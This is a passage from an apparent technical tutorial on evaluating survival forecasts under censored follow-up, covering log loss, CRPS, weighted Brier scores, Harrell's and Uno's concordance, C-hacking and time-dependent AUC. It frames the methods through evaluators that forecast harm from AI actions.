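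- −log f̂(Y) if somebody saw the harm (D = 1),
- −log Ŝ(Y) if follow-up ended first (D = 0).

The log loss includes every action, even those whose outcomes at the horizon are unknown, and needs no weights. For example, suppose an evaluator gives each of the eight actions the same constant risk of λ per day, so that Ŝ(t) = exp(−λt) and f̂(t) = λ exp(−λt). With λ = 0.005, A3 (harm on day 30) scores 5.45, A4 (lost on day 40) scores 0.20, and A7 (lost on day 100) scores 0.50. The eight scores add up to 460λ − 3 log λ, because the actions were under follow-up for 460 days in all and three of them caused harm. This total is lowest at λ = 3/460, which implies a 0.444 probability of harm by day 90, close to the Kaplan-Meier estimate of 0.453. Leaving out A2, A4 and A6 would remove 140 harmless days of follow-up, raising the best λ to 3/320 and the implied probability to 0.57.

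### Why log loss needs no model of follow-up

If censoring is conditionally independent, then among actions with the same recorded features, a harm enters the records on day t with density f(t)G(t), because the harm must happen that day while follow-up is still running. The density of follow-up ending on day t without harm is g(t)S(t), where g is the density of C. An evaluator's forecast implies the same two expressions with f̂ and Ŝ in place of f and S. If we score each evaluator by minus the logarithm of the density its forecast implies for the record, G and g add the same amount to every evaluator's score. We can therefore drop them without affecting comparisons, which leaves log loss.

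The proof that log loss is proper uses the same two densities. The expected score of a forecast minus that of the truth is

∫ f(t)G(t) log[f(t)/f̂(t)] dt + ∫ g(t)S(t) log[S(t)/Ŝ(t)] dt.

Multiplying the top and bottom of the first fraction by G(t), and of the second by g(t), turns this into the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the records that the truth produces and those that the forecast implies. This standard measure of how much two distributions differ is never negative, and it is zero only if they are the same. So no forecast has a lower expected log loss than the truth, and a forecast that ties with the truth must agree with it at every time that follow-up can reach. The argument requires no estimate of G, but it does require the independence assumption, so log loss is also unreliable when an operator stops watching the actions she privately considers safe.

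Zobolas and colleagues prove the result for independent censoring, but claim that it fails when some actions never cause harm and some never leave follow-up. In their counterexample, each of these shares is 20 per cent, and a forecast that puts the harmless share at 10 per cent scores better than the true forecast by 0.0117. As with the Brier score, their integral omits the records that stay open for ever, which are 4 per cent of the total. On each of these records, the true forecast scores −log 0.2 and the false one −log 0.1, a difference of 0.693. Including them shifts the comparison by 0.028 and puts the true forecast ahead by 0.016. Log loss therefore remains usable when most actions are harmless.

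### What log loss costs

An evaluator that states only the chance of harm by day 90 cannot be scored this way, because it has not given a density. Many survival models also lack a usable density. A Kaplan-Meier curve, for instance, is a step function, with zero density between the steps. Analysts usually join the points with straight lines and use the slopes as densities.

The infinite penalty is a safeguard, but it also creates a practical problem, because a single harm at a time to which the evaluator gave zero density outweighs any number of good forecasts. An analyst can set a minimum density, but the choice of minimum then determines the penalty for such a harm, which is 13.8 points with a minimum of one in a million and 27.6 with one in a trillion.

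The size of a score also means little on its own, because it depends on the unit of time. A density of 0.005 per day is about 0.0002 per hour, so switching from days to hours adds log 24, or 3.18, to the score for each observed harm. The change is the same for all evaluators, so it doesn't affect their ranking.

Log loss on censored records does not estimate the log loss on complete outcomes. In simulations by Jonkers and colleagues, the true forecast averaged 1.07 on complete outcomes and 0.38, 0.74 and 0.34 under three patterns of censoring. This difference can change which of two imperfect evaluators scores better. Suppose that 10 per cent of actions cause harm in the first 30 days and another 10 per cent by day 90. Alder gives the correct risk for the first period, but gives actions that are still harmless on day 30 a 30 per cent risk of causing harm by day 90, when the true figure is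 11 per cent. Birch puts the risk in the first period at 20 per cent and gives the correct risk for the second. Both are right about how the risk is spread within each period. With complete follow-up to day 90, Alder's expected log loss is 0.092 higher than the true forecast's, and Birch's is 0.037 higher. If 70 per cent of the actions leave follow-up on day 30, Alder's excess drops to 0.028 while Birch's stays at 0.037, so Alder ranks first. The weighted Brier score, with the right G, estimates the same quantity in both cases.

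### Nine models and a known truth

Zobolas and colleagues also included log loss in their experiment with nine fitted models, in which the integrated Brier score did better than the fixed-time one. The true times followed a log-normal distribution that depended on two features and their interaction. The spread was three times as large in one group as in the other, so the two groups' curves crossed. The researchers fitted each model to 1,000 records. One model had the correct form, two had the right structure but a different family of distributions, and three were log-normal with parts missing. The others were a Cox model (in which features multiply the risk by a constant factor), a random survival forest (an average of many decision trees), and a Kaplan-Meier curve that ignored all features.

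The researchers scored the models twice, with about 24 per cent and about 64 per cent of outcomes censored. They compared each model's excess loss, which is its score minus the score the true curves would get, with the average gap between its curves and the true ones.

Log loss separated the models most clearly. At 24 per cent censoring, two of the incomplete log-normal models were about equally far from the truth. Their log losses differed clearly, but their integrated Brier scores overlapped. Neither score could separate the correct model from a log-logistic one with nearly the same curves. At 64 per cent censoring, the order of the two incomplete models by distance from the truth reversed. Their order by integrated Brier score also reversed, but their order by log loss did not. This can happen because log loss measures errors in the density, not the gap between curves.

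The fixed-time Brier score did worst, partly because the researchers evaluated it at time 5. Their stated censoring rates imply that G(5) is about 0.69 in the lightly censored data and 0.11 in the heavily censored data, so confirmed harmless records had weights of about 1.5 and 9.5. In the heavily censored data, the integrated score stopped at time 3.35, where the weight is only about 4.5.

The integrated Brier score occasionally ranked a nearly correct model above the true one, but log loss never did so on test sets of 1,000 records. Zobolas and colleagues count this in favour of log loss, but a nearly correct model should sometimes beat the true one by chance under any score. That this never happened with log loss may be due to how they computed the densities. They repeated the test with fewer time points, on test sets of 250 records. The table gives mean log loss at 24 per cent censoring.

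| Forecast | 16 time points | 76 time points | 758 time points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth, exact density | 1.500 | 1.503 | 1.501 |
| Truth, density from slopes | 1.581 | 1.517 | 1.501 |
| Correctly specified model | 1.583 | 1.531 | 1.722 |
| Kaplan-Meier curve | 2.010 | 1.802 | 2.041 |
| Random survival forest | 2.500 | 2.936 | 3.073 |

A coarse grid replaces the density at each time with an average over a wide interval. Harms tend to occur when the true density is high, so averaging worsens the true forecast's score. A wrong forecast often has too little density at the times when harms occur, so averaging can improve its score. Zobolas and colleagues give this explanation, and it is consistent with the forest's results.

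It does not fit the correctly specified model. That model has six parameters, and estimating them from 1,000 records should add about 6/2,000 = 0.003 to the expected log loss. On the 758-point grid the excess is 0.22. The true curve shows no such error on the same grid, so the error must come from the models' predictions, perhaps from rounding, which would be magnified by taking a slope between two very close time points. Between 76 and 758 points, the fitted models' scores rise by similar amounts, 0.19 to 0.24, except for the forest's, which rises by 0.14, so the order of the models is probably sound. The fact that the true curve always scores best is weaker evidence, because an error that added 0.2 to every fitted model's score would put the true curve first under almost any scoring rule.

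They advise using a dense grid, the same one for every model, and comparing log losses only within one data set. That advice still holds. Heavier censoring lowers every model's log loss, because censored cases are scored by −log Ŝ, which is usually smaller than the −log f̂ used for observed events.

### A plausible score that fails

A score can look like a sensible adaptation to censoring and still reward a false forecast. With complete outcomes, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is the Brier score added up over all horizons:

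∫ F̂(s)² ds from 0 to T, plus ∫ Ŝ(s)² ds from T onwards.

The first part penalises probability of harm placed too early, and the second penalises probability placed too late. In 2020 Anand Avati and colleagues proposed a survival version that keeps both parts when somebody saw the harm. When follow-up ended first, it keeps only the first part, up to Y, because nobody knows what happened after Y. Avati and colleagues argued that the score was proper but gave no formal proof, and in 2022 David Rindt and colleagues argued that it was improper.

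Zobolas and colleagues give a counterexample that anyone can check. Let T and C both be exponential with rate 1, and let the evaluator forecast an exponential with rate μ. The expected score is

(2μ³ + μ + 2) / (4μ(μ + 1)(μ + 2)).

The true forecast, μ = 1, scores 0.2083. The false forecast μ = 1.5, in which harm comes a third sooner on average, gets a better score of 0.1952. A forecast of μ = 2, twice the true rate, gets the same score as the true forecast.

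The cause is the same error that biases simple counts. The survival CRPS is an integrated Brier score that, at each horizon s, counts only the harms seen by s and the actions still under follow-up at s. It drops the unknown outcomes without reweighting the rest. The forecast that scores best at s is therefore too high, as the simple harm rate was. In the example it is 0.76 at time 1, while the true probability of harm is 0.63. An evaluator trained on this score would learn to raise too many alarms, and more data would not fix this.

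### Censoring the forecast along with the outcome

The method that Jonkers and colleagues applied to the Brier score avoids this error, and it works for other proper scores too. Suppose first that we know the follow-up of an action ends on day c. The record can then show either a harm on a particular day up to c or no harm by c. The method turns the forecast into a forecast of that record by keeping the forecast density up to day c and merging everything later into one outcome with probability Ŝ(c). We then use an ordinary proper score to compare the censored forecast with the censored record.

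If somebody saw a harm and C is unknown, the second step averages the score over the values of C that are still possible, as it did for the Brier score. If follow-up ended before anybody saw a harm, C equals Y, so no averaging is needed.

The proof uses the fact that averaging over the possible values of C and then over all records gives the same result as averaging over records in which C was always known. For each known c, the true forecast, once censored, is the true distribution of the censored record, so no other forecast can have a better expected score. Because this holds for every c, it also holds after averaging over C. If the ordinary score is strictly proper, a forecast can tie with the true one only by matching it wherever follow-up can reach.

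If the ordinary score is log loss, the penalty for a harm on day Y is −log f̂(Y) whatever c would have been, so the averaging changes nothing and G drops out. The penalty for a lost action is −log Ŝ(Y). The recipe therefore gives the log loss for censored records. Unusually, this score does not require G, because its penalty for a harm depends only on the forecast at the moment of the harm.

The CRPS still depends on G, because the recipe multiplies Ŝ(s)² in the second integral by G(s)/G(Y), the chance that follow-up would have lasted until s given that it lasted until Y. Avati's version lacks this factor. With the factor, the score correctly ranks the truth (0.167) ahead of the forecast with rate 1.5 (0.179) in the exponential example.

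With the Brier score, the recipe gives the weighted score multiplied by G(τ). This factor affects the ranking only if G(τ) varies between kinds of action. If it does, leaving the factor in gives more influence to the kinds that are more often followed to the horizon. That can reverse the order of two imperfect evaluators, as the sample made up mostly of code changes did. Only the weighted score estimates the Brier score for all actions, so it is the one to use for choosing between evaluators.

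### Weights from the evaluator's own forecast

Another way to handle a lost action is to divide it between its possible outcomes. Yanagisawa (2023), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis*, analyses scores of this type. One of them is the pinball loss, which judges a forecast of a quantile, such as the day by which half of all actions will have caused harm. For an action lost on day c, before the true α-quantile, the censored version counts a share w as harm on day c and the rest as harm in the distant future. The right share is

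w = (α − F(c)) / (1 − F(c)),

the probability that an action harmless on day c causes harm before the quantile. If α is 0.5 and F(c) is 0.2, w is 0.375. Yanagisawa proves that the score is proper if w is correct.

The condition is hard to meet because w depends on the true F(c), which is part of what the evaluators are trying to forecast. When training a model, researchers can start from a rough forecast, compute w from it, improve the forecast, and repeat until both stop changing. Yanagisawa cites a 2022 paper by Tim Pearce and colleagues in which this method worked well. It is poorly suited to comparing finished forecasts, because each evaluator's own forecast would fill in the missing outcomes used to score it.

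Suppose forecasts are judged by the Brier score, each action has a 0.30 risk of harm by day 90, and 80 per cent of actions, chosen at random, are lost to follow-up on the first day. With correct weights, each lost action counts as 0.30 harm and 0.70 no harm. The scores are then the same as on complete outcomes, 0.21 for an honest forecast of 0.30 and 0.30 for a forecast of zero. If the weights come from the forecast itself, a forecast of zero counts every lost action as harmless, so those actions add nothing to its score. Its score falls to 0.06, which is better than the 0.21 the honest forecast still gets.

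When harm is rare, losing track of a small share of actions is enough to make zero the best-scoring forecast. With a true risk of 1 per cent, this happens once about 2 per cent of the actions are lost to follow-up on the first day. A company would create the same incentive to forecast zero if it asked each harm evaluator to label its own open cases and then scored the evaluator on those labels.

Jonkers and colleagues tested such scores on simulated samples of 1,000 records. In regime A, follow-up stopped at the same time for every action and left half of the harms unseen. In regime B, follow-up ended at random, with 20 per cent censored. In regime C, it depended on recorded features, with 51 per cent censored. Regime D was a stress test. In each regime, they ranked the true forecast against four false ones, from 1 to 5. The table shows the true forecast's rank when the weights came from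 the forecast being scored.

| Score | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log score | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Brier score over all time intervals | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Brier score at fixed times | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Pinball loss | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ranked probability score (CRPS on a time grid) | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

With weights from the true distribution, all five scores ranked the true forecast first in every regime, as expected from Yanagisawa's condition. The four scores that Jonkers and colleagues built with their own method did too.

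The last places in regime D arise because its setup favours certain false forecasts. Half of the harms occur shortly after time 10 and half after time 20, and follow-up ends for 60 per cent of the actions just before the first group of harms. The false forecasts put at most 5 per cent of the probability on the early group and nearly all the rest on the late one. When they are scored with their own weights, almost every action lost to follow-up counts as a late harm, as they predicted. The best false forecast then gets a fixed-time Brier score of 0.0184, against 0.0250 for the true forecast. With correct weights, the same false forecast gets 0.0422.

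Real records are unlikely to be arranged so badly, but regimes A and C are ordinary, and the true forecast scored worse than a false one there too. Some of the gaps were small, such as 0.984 against 0.980 for the log score in A. The gap was larger for the ranked probability score in A, where the true forecast scored 1.68 and a false one scored 1.47. B, the only regime where no false forecast beat the true one, also has the least censoring. This fits the arithmetic above, since an evaluator can gain less when there are fewer outcomes it can fill in for itself.

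Jonkers and colleagues therefore estimate G separately from the forecasts and use the same estimate for every evaluator. An error in that estimate can still distort the ranking, but no evaluator can change the estimate by changing its own forecast.

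## Harrell's and Uno's concordance

Concordance, unlike the Brier score and log loss, depends only on the order in which the evaluator ranks actions by risk. It is the probability that, of two randomly chosen actions, the one that causes harm first is the one the evaluator rated riskier. If r is the risk rating, concordance is

P(r₁ > r₂ | T₁ < T₂).

A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random ranking scores 0.5. *Boosting the concordance index for survival data* (Mayr and Schmid, 2013) cites an estimate of 0.67 for the Gail model, a well-known model of breast-cancer risk. Pairs in which neither action ever causes harm do not count, so if 1 per cent of actions cause harm, only about 2 per cent of pairs count.

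### The pairs that Harrell's index can use

When follow-up is incomplete, we often cannot tell which of two actions caused harm first. Frank Harrell and colleagues proposed in 1982 to count only the pairs in which the earlier observed time marks a harm. In the table of eight actions, A1 caused harm on day 10, when the other seven were still being followed and had caused none. A1 therefore came first in all seven of its pairs, whatever happened later. Follow-up of A2 ended on day 20, so we cannot tell whether it caused harm before A3 did on day 30, and that pair is unusable.

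The harm on day 10 gives 7 usable pairs, the harm on day 30 gives 5, and the harm on day 60 gives 3. That makes 15 of the 28 possible pairs. Harrell's index is the share of usable pairs in which the action that caused harm first had the higher rating. (Ties in the rating usually count as half.)

Suppose two evaluators, P and Q, rank the eight actions as follows, from riskiest to safest:

- P: A1, A3, A2, A4, A6, A7, A8, A5
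- Q: A3, A5, A2, A4, A1, A6, A7, A8

P scores higher than Q on Harrell's index, 0.80 to 0.73. P orders all the pairs for A1 and A3 correctly but none of the three for A5, which makes 12 of 15. Q orders only three of A1's seven pairs correctly but all the pairs for A3 and A5, which makes 11 of 15.

### Why the result depends on follow-up

A pair whose first harm comes on day t is usable only if both actions are still under follow-up that day. If follow-up is unrelated to harm and to the actions' features, the probability of this is G(t)². For example, if half of all actions are still under follow-up on day 60, only a quarter of the pairs whose first harm comes that day are usable.

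Faruk, Palczewski and Aivaliotis (2025), in *A new discrimination measure for assessing predictive performance of non-linear survival models*, give the value that Harrell's index approaches as the sample grows:

P(r₁ > r₂ | T₁ < T₂, T₁ < C₁, T₁ < C₂).

Concordance should not depend on the two conditions on C, because how well an evaluator orders actions does not depend on how long they are followed. Let c(t) be the probability that an action causing harm on day t had a higher rating than one still harmless on that day. Concordance on complete outcomes is an average of c(t) with weights f(t)S(t). Harrell's index approaches an average of c(t) with weights f(t)S(t)G(t)², which underweights late harms. The two averages agree if the evaluator orders early and late harms equally well, or if nearly all actions have the same length of follow-up.

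Suppose P and Q then rate many thousands of actions, of which 10 per cent cause harm in the first 30 days and another 10 per cent by day 90. P ranks 90 per cent of pairs correctly when the first harm falls in the first 30 days (early pairs) and 60 per cent when it comes later (late pairs). Q ranks 75 per cent of early pairs and 80 per cent of late pairs correctly. With complete follow-up to day 90, early pairs make up 53 per cent of the total, and concordance is 0.76 for P and 0.77 for Q. If half of the actions leave follow-up on day 30, three quarters of the late pairs are lost and early pairs make up 82 per cent of the rest. Harrell's index then approaches 0.85 for P and 0.76 for Q, so Q appears clearly worse even though it is better over the full 90 days. A larger sample would make these estimates more precise but would not correct the ranking.

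### Uno's weights

The remedy resembles the one for the Brier score. Uno, Cai and colleagues (2009), in *On The C-Statistics For Evaluating Overall Adequacy Of Risk Prediction Procedures*, give each usable pair a weight of 1/G(Y)², where Y is the day of the harm, and leave out harms on or after a cut-off time τ. The index is

(sum of 1/G(Yᵢ)² over usable pairs with Yᵢ < τ and rᵢ > rⱼ) / (sum of 1/G(Yᵢ)² over all usable pairs with Yᵢ < τ),

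where i is the action that caused harm first. The weight has a square because two actions have to remain under follow-up, and the Brier score needs only one. G cancels as it does there, and in large samples the index approaches

P(r₁ > r₂ | T₁ < T₂, T₁ < τ),

which does not involve C at all.

This result has three conditions. C must be independent of both the harm time and the features the evaluator uses to compute its ratings. If follow-up differs between kinds of action, the weights must too. The analyst must fix the cut-off τ in advance, and some actions must have a chance of follow-up beyond τ. Faruk and colleagues found a gap in the original proof and add the condition that the estimate of G must stay above a known positive constant up to τ. In practice, τ should come well before the last few actions leave follow-up.

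The cut-off τ applies only to the action in each pair that causes harm first. The other action may cause harm after τ or never, so the measure can be used even when a large share of actions are harmless. But the choice of cut-off also determines which mistakes count, as the upper limit of the integrated Brier score does. In the example with thousands of actions, P would score better with a cut-off at day 30 and Q would score better with a cut-off at day 90, and both results would be correct.

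For the eight actions, we use τ = 90 and the earlier Kaplan-Meier estimate of G, which is 1 on day 10, 6/7 on day 30 and 24/35 on day 60.

| Day of first harm | Weight per pair | All usable pairs, weighted | P's correct pairs, weighted | Q's correct pairs, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 | 3.00 |
| 30 | 1.36 | 6.81 | 6.81 | 6.81 |
| 60 | 2.13 | 6.38 | 0 | 6.38 |
| Total | | 20.19 | 13.81 | 16.19 |

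Uno's index is 0.68 for P and 0.80 for Q, which reverses Harrell's ranking. P gets four more pairs right than Q on day 10, and Q gets three more right than P on day 60. Harrell's index counts these pairs equally, so P comes out ahead. Uno's index gives each day-60 pair a weight of about 2.13 to account for similar pairs lost to censoring, so Q's three extra pairs count as 6.38 against P's four.

These eight actions illustrate the reversal but cannot show which evaluator is better. If A2, A4 and A6 never caused harm, concordance up to day 90 on complete outcomes would be 0.72 for P and 0.78 for Q. If they caused harm on days 25, 50 and 85, after follow-up on them had ended, it would be 0.85 for P and 0.74 for Q. Also, all of P's mistakes among the usable pairs involve one action, A5.

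### How large the bias is, and in which direction

When nearly everybody has the same length of follow-up, the two indices barely differ. Uno and colleagues applied both to 3,087 people in the Framingham Heart Study, most of whom had between 10 and 13 years of follow-up. With cut-offs of 8, 10 and 12 years, Uno's index gave results very similar to Harrell's 0.75. With a cut-off of 14 years, its standard error was much larger because few people remained in the study that long.

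Their simulations tested the confidence intervals for the new index, not the size of Harrell's bias. They based the simulated patients on a breast-cancer study, with about 70 per cent of outcomes censored by year 15 and a true concordance of 0.75. The 95 per cent intervals contained the true value in about 97 per cent of samples of 300 patients and 95 per cent of samples of 500. These results support using Uno's index at such sample sizes when its assumptions hold, as they did in the simulations.

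According to Mayr and Schmid, Harrell's index has a notable upward bias that tends to grow with the share of censored outcomes. Applied researchers have adopted this view. For example, *Leveraging single-cell foundation models for accurate survival outcome prediction* uses Harrell's index as its main measure and adds Uno's as a check, because Harrell's may be too high under heavy censoring.

However, the bias need not be upward. Faruk and colleagues varied the rate of censoring in simulated test data and found that an unweighted index closely related to Harrell's could be too high or too low. The direction depended on whether the forecasts were more accurate at times with little censoring or at times with much. The error persisted as the sample grew, whereas the error of their weighted version disappeared. Perhaps the bias is usually upward simply because features recorded at the start tend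 to predict the next week better than the next year.

Real data can show larger gaps. In *The C-index illusion*, da Silva and Alvares (2026) reproduced a published model of hard-drive failures that scores 0.96 on Harrell's index and 0.87 on Uno's. The difference of 0.09 doesn't cleanly measure Harrell's bias, because the data violate the assumption behind both indices. To match the original study, they included every failed drive but only healthy drives more than seven years old, so a young drive could enter the data only by failing.

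### Why the bias does not cancel

Karim (2026), in *Does a Developed Comorbidity Index Really Add Value?*, asks whether a new comorbidity index, a score that sums up a patient's other illnesses, predicts survival better than a standard one. Karim argues that the bias in Harrell's concordance does not in general cancel when we compare two scores. The bias depends on how a score orders patients relative to their censoring times, so two scores that order patients differently have different biases.

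Harrell's index can have very different errors for two evaluators. In the example with thousands of actions, it overstated P's concordance by 0.09 and understated Q's by 0.01. The errors would be equal if both evaluators had the same c(t) on every day, but then their true concordances would also be equal. The errors can also be equal if one evaluator is better than the other by the same margin on every day, but we can't assume this when comparing, say, a language model with a panel of security engineers.

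Karim therefore uses Uno's index for his confirmatory analysis, while noting that this requires a correct model of censoring.

### Squared weights and errors in G

Squaring the weights roughly doubles the relative effect of a small error in G, and increases the effect of a large error even more. If the true G(60) is 0.60 and the analyst estimates 0.50, the weight in the Brier score is 2 instead of 1.67, which is 20 per cent too high. In Uno's index it is 4 instead of 2.78, which is 44 per cent too high. Among the eight actions, Q ranks above P when G(60) is below 0.87. The estimate of 0.69 is based on two actions that dropped out, A2 and A4. If only one had dropped out, the estimate would have been close to 0.87, where the ranking reverses.

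Estimates of Uno's index also depend on the software used. da Silva and Alvares compared two open-source implementations on simulated data from an experiment by Lillelund and colleagues. The two agreed closely when C was independent of T. When C and T were strongly related, with a rank correlation of 0.5, one overstated the true concordance by 0.066 and the other by 0.135. da Silva and Alvares attribute the difference to how each library estimates G, handles tied times and truncates extreme weights.

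Errors this large can hide a decline in performance. In the original experiment, the model's true concordance fell from 0.634 under independent censoring to 0.618 at a rank correlation of 0.5, because the model had learned from distorted records. The two implementations would have given about 0.68 and 0.75, so the model would have seemed to improve. Mayr and Schmid cite simulations in which Uno's index was remarkably robust to violations of its assumption about censoring, but it was not robust to the violation in this experiment.

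For the hard drives, nobody knows how strongly follow-up and failure are related, so da Silva and Alvares recalculated Uno's index under a range of assumptions. It fell from 0.87 with no dependence to about 0.80 with moderate or strong dependence. We can use a sensitivity analysis like this to see how much of a lead could be due to the assumption about dependence, but not to find the right value.

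### Turning a curve into one number

Both indices need a single rating r for each action, but a harm evaluator gives a curve, F(t). When two actions' curves cross, which action gets the higher rating depends on how we summarize the curves. Suppose an evaluator gives a web request a 20 per cent probability of harm by day 30 and 22 per cent by day 90, and gives a code change 5 per cent by day 30 and 40 per cent by day 90. The web request is rated riskier if we use F(30) as r, but the code change is rated riskier if we use F(90).

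*Avoiding C-hacking when evaluating survival distribution predictions with discrimination measures* (Sonabend, Bender and Vollmer, 2021) examines the usual ways of turning a predicted survival curve into a single risk score. One is to use the forecast probability at a chosen time. This is easy to explain and suits an overseer with a 90-day horizon, although concordance is not a proper measure of risk by a fixed date.

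Another way to turn a predicted curve into a single rating is to take the mean or median time to harm. This works badly for AI actions, most of which never cause harm. The median exists only if the evaluator thinks harm is more likely than not, and the mean is infinite if there is any chance that harm never comes. Analysts can force the curve down to zero after the end of follow-up, but then the rating depends on the part of the curve they made up.

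Sonabend and colleagues prefer to sum the cumulative hazard, −log Ŝ(t), over all the times at which the software returns a forecast. They consider this the most robust option because it needs no assumption about what happens after follow-up ends. The result still depends on which times are included. For days 30 and 90, the web request totals 0.47 and the code change 0.56. Adding day 15, when their forecast probabilities of harm are 15 and 2 per cent, brings the totals to 0.63 and 0.58, so the web request now ranks as riskier. A grid with many early times therefore tends to rank actions as riskier if their harm is forecast to come early.

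In 2005, Laura Antolini and colleagues introduced an index that doesn't need a single rating for each action. For each usable pair, it compares the two forecast curves on the day of the first harm, so the order of two actions can change over time. It counts pairs without weights, so it has the same bias from censoring as Harrell's. Faruk and colleagues weight the pairs in Antolini's index by Uno's 1/G².

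Even without censoring, however, the true curves may not get the best value of Antolini's index. In the example, suppose both forecasts are correct and risk builds up evenly between day 30 and day 90. The web request has the higher cumulative probability of harm until day 57. But if both actions are still harmless on day 30, a first harm soon afterwards is about 15 times as likely to come from the code change. Antolini's index would therefore count nearly all pairs with a first harm at that time against the true forecasts. An evaluator could get a better value by falsely raising the code change's curve above the web request's just after day 30.

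### Choosing the winner by choosing the summary

Sonabend and colleagues fitted a Cox model and a random survival forest to two thirds of a small standard data set on rats and computed concordance on the remaining third. The table shows how much the results can differ when the same forecast curves are used in different ways.

| Method | Cox model | Random survival forest |
|---|---|---|
| Antolini's index | 0.852 | 0.757 |
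| Probability at a randomly chosen time | 0.859 | 0.851 |
| Probability at the best time for the forest | 0.859 | 0.897 |
| Mean time, with the curve forced to zero | 0.859 | 0.871 |
| Mean time, with the curve left unfinished | 0.141 | 0.104 |
| Sum of the cumulative hazard | 0.859 | 0.878 |

A researcher could make the Cox model come out ahead by reporting Antolini's index, or the forest by reporting concordance computed from the sum of the cumulative hazard. The Cox model's result hardly changes because its curves never cross, so nearly every summary of them ranks the cases the same way. The forest's curves cross, so different summaries can rank the cases differently, which gives the researcher more results to choose from.

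The very low values for the unfinished curves mean that the actions are ranked in almost exactly the reverse order. The software probably calculated each mean using only the harm predicted within the period the curve covers, leaving out the remaining probability. An action with a 10 per cent risk of harm around day 50 then gets a "mean" of 5 days, and one with a 40 per cent risk gets 20 days, so the safer action appears to cause harm sooner. This mistake is easy to spot when the value is 0.141, but the result could look plausible in a data set where some curves are nearly complete and others are not.

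Sonabend and colleagues call such selective comparison "C-hacking", by analogy with p-hacking, which means trying analyses until one gives a significant result. C-hacking can be unintentional. All nine comparison studies in their literature search compared Cox-type models, which supply a risk number, with random survival forests, which supply only curves, so a person or a piece of software had to choose how to reduce each curve to one number. Sonabend and colleagues recommend stating the method before the experiment or reporting results for a wide range of methods. The first option is better for harm evaluators, because a wide range of results still leaves the buyer to pick one.

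Karim's paper is mainly about a related problem, which arises when a team chooses among many evaluators after seeing their scores. Suppose a team builds 100 versions of a score, keeps the one with the highest concordance, and compares it with a fixed standard. The winner's high concordance is partly due to luck, but the usual correction treats the winner as the only version tried. In Karim's simulations, nominal 95 per cent intervals then contained the true difference only 70 per cent of the time, against 94 per cent with a single version. When the new score had no real advantage, the team would wrongly claim an advantage about 30 per cent of the time instead of 2.5 per cent.

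A larger sample does not fix this, because the share due to luck and the width of the interval shrink together. Karim corrects for it by resampling the data many times and repeating the whole selection in each resample, while leaving the standard unchanged. This raised coverage to about 92 per cent.

### The case against relying on concordance

Lillelund and colleagues cite a 2023 review in which more than 80 per cent of survival studies used a concordance index as their main measure. They argue that many of these studies aimed to predict something concordance does not assess. In one of their examples, a transformer model was meant to predict when patients with acute leukaemia would have an event, but its developers evaluated it only with Harrell's index.

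They also consider the defence that concordance can serve as a general indicator because models that score better on it tend to do better on other measures too. They reply that a good ranking does not guarantee accurate probabilities or times. The link between concordance and other measures is probably weakest for models trained only to rank, some of which did poorly on error and calibration when researchers reproduced them.

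da Silva and Alvares looked for such problems in published work outside medicine. They reproduced models from three studies, on hard-drive failures, defaults on peer-to-peer loans, and users who stop taking part in online communities. They chose studies that reported concordance, and none of the three had reported a measure of calibration or a proper score. Before testing, they registered five hypotheses, and they corrected for testing several at once.

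The clearest result is for the hard drives, where the model with a concordance of 0.96 failed a test of whether its probabilities matched the observed failures. It predicted an average failure risk of 3.1 per cent by 12 months and 12.4 per cent by 36 months, but the observed rates were 4.3 and 14.6 per cent. No drive left follow-up before 36 months, so censoring cannot explain the difference. The test used the same drives that the model was fitted to, and with almost 18,000 of them even a small error is statistically significant. Still, an overseer who relied on the 12-month figure would underestimate the number of failures by more than a quarter.

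Two other hypotheses received weaker support. Treating early repayment of a loan as ordinary censoring raised the estimated 12-month default rate from 20.0 to 22.2 per cent. This met the registered rule, which required a large enough gap in at least three rating groups. But da Silva and Alvares had expected five groups and found seven, and the result does not meet the rule if it means three fifths of the groups. In the online communities, one model's Brier score worsened from 0.163 at 12 months to 0.194 at 36 months. A forecast that ignored all features worsened about as much, so the later outcomes may have been harder to predict.

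The remaining two hypotheses failed. No single measurement accounted for the hard-drive model's concordance, although removing three related measurements of age and use together lowered it from 0.96 to 0.87. The researchers also did not establish that concordance and the integrated Brier score rank models differently. The two rankings agreed for the hard drives and the online communities. They disagreed for the loans, but there were only two loan models, too few for a meaningful test.

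The disagreement over the loans is also doubtful because the Brier scores may be wrong. The model with the higher concordance, 0.656 against 0.650, had the worse integrated Brier score, 0.547 against 0.481. A forecast of 0.50 for every loan at every horizon would score 0.25 if the censoring weights averaged 1, so either both models were far worse than that forecast or the weights were wrong. If the weights were wrong, the order of the two Brier scores is little evidence of which model forecasts better.

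The count is therefore three of the five hypotheses on the literal reading of the rules and two on the stricter one. da Silva and Alvares decline to draw an overall conclusion from it, and three studies are too few to show how common the problems are. But their hard-drive result confirms on real data that predictions can be in nearly perfect order while their probabilities are clearly too low.

### When the order is what the user needs

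Lillelund and colleagues still recommend concordance, along with AUC, when the task is to set priorities, such as deciding which patients should get a scarce treatment first. An AI developer has a similar task if its security team can examine only a few of each day's actions. The team only needs to rank them, so an evaluator that halves every probability is as useful as one that gets them right. But a rule that halts any action with more than a 5 per cent risk of harm requires accurate probabilities.

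Even for setting priorities, concordance may give the less useful list a higher score, because it counts a pair at the bottom of the list as much as a pair at the top. Suppose 20 of 1,000 actions will cause harm and the team can examine only 20. One evaluator puts ten of the harmful actions at the top and scatters the other ten evenly through the rest of the list. Another puts 147 harmless actions first, then all 20 harmful ones, then everything else. Ignoring the few pairs in which both actions cause harm, concordance is 0.75 for the first list and 0.85 for the second. Yet by examining the top 20 actions, the team would find ten harmful ones with the first list and none with the second.

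## AUC at a fixed horizon

An overseer who acts on the 90-day risk needs to know which actions cause harm by day 90, and may not care in what order they do so. The time-dependent AUC measures how well an evaluator's ratings separate these actions from the rest. It is the probability that an action that has caused harm by τ had a higher rating than one that has not:

AUC(τ) = P(r₁ > r₂ | T₁ ≤ τ, T₂ > τ).

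As with concordance, ties count as half and a random rating scores 0.5.

AUC stands for "area under the curve". Suppose a security team flags every action rated above some threshold. At each threshold, the team catches some share of the harmful actions and wrongly flags some share of the harmless ones. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the first share against the second for all thresholds, and the area under it equals the probability described above.

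### Two ways to pair the actions

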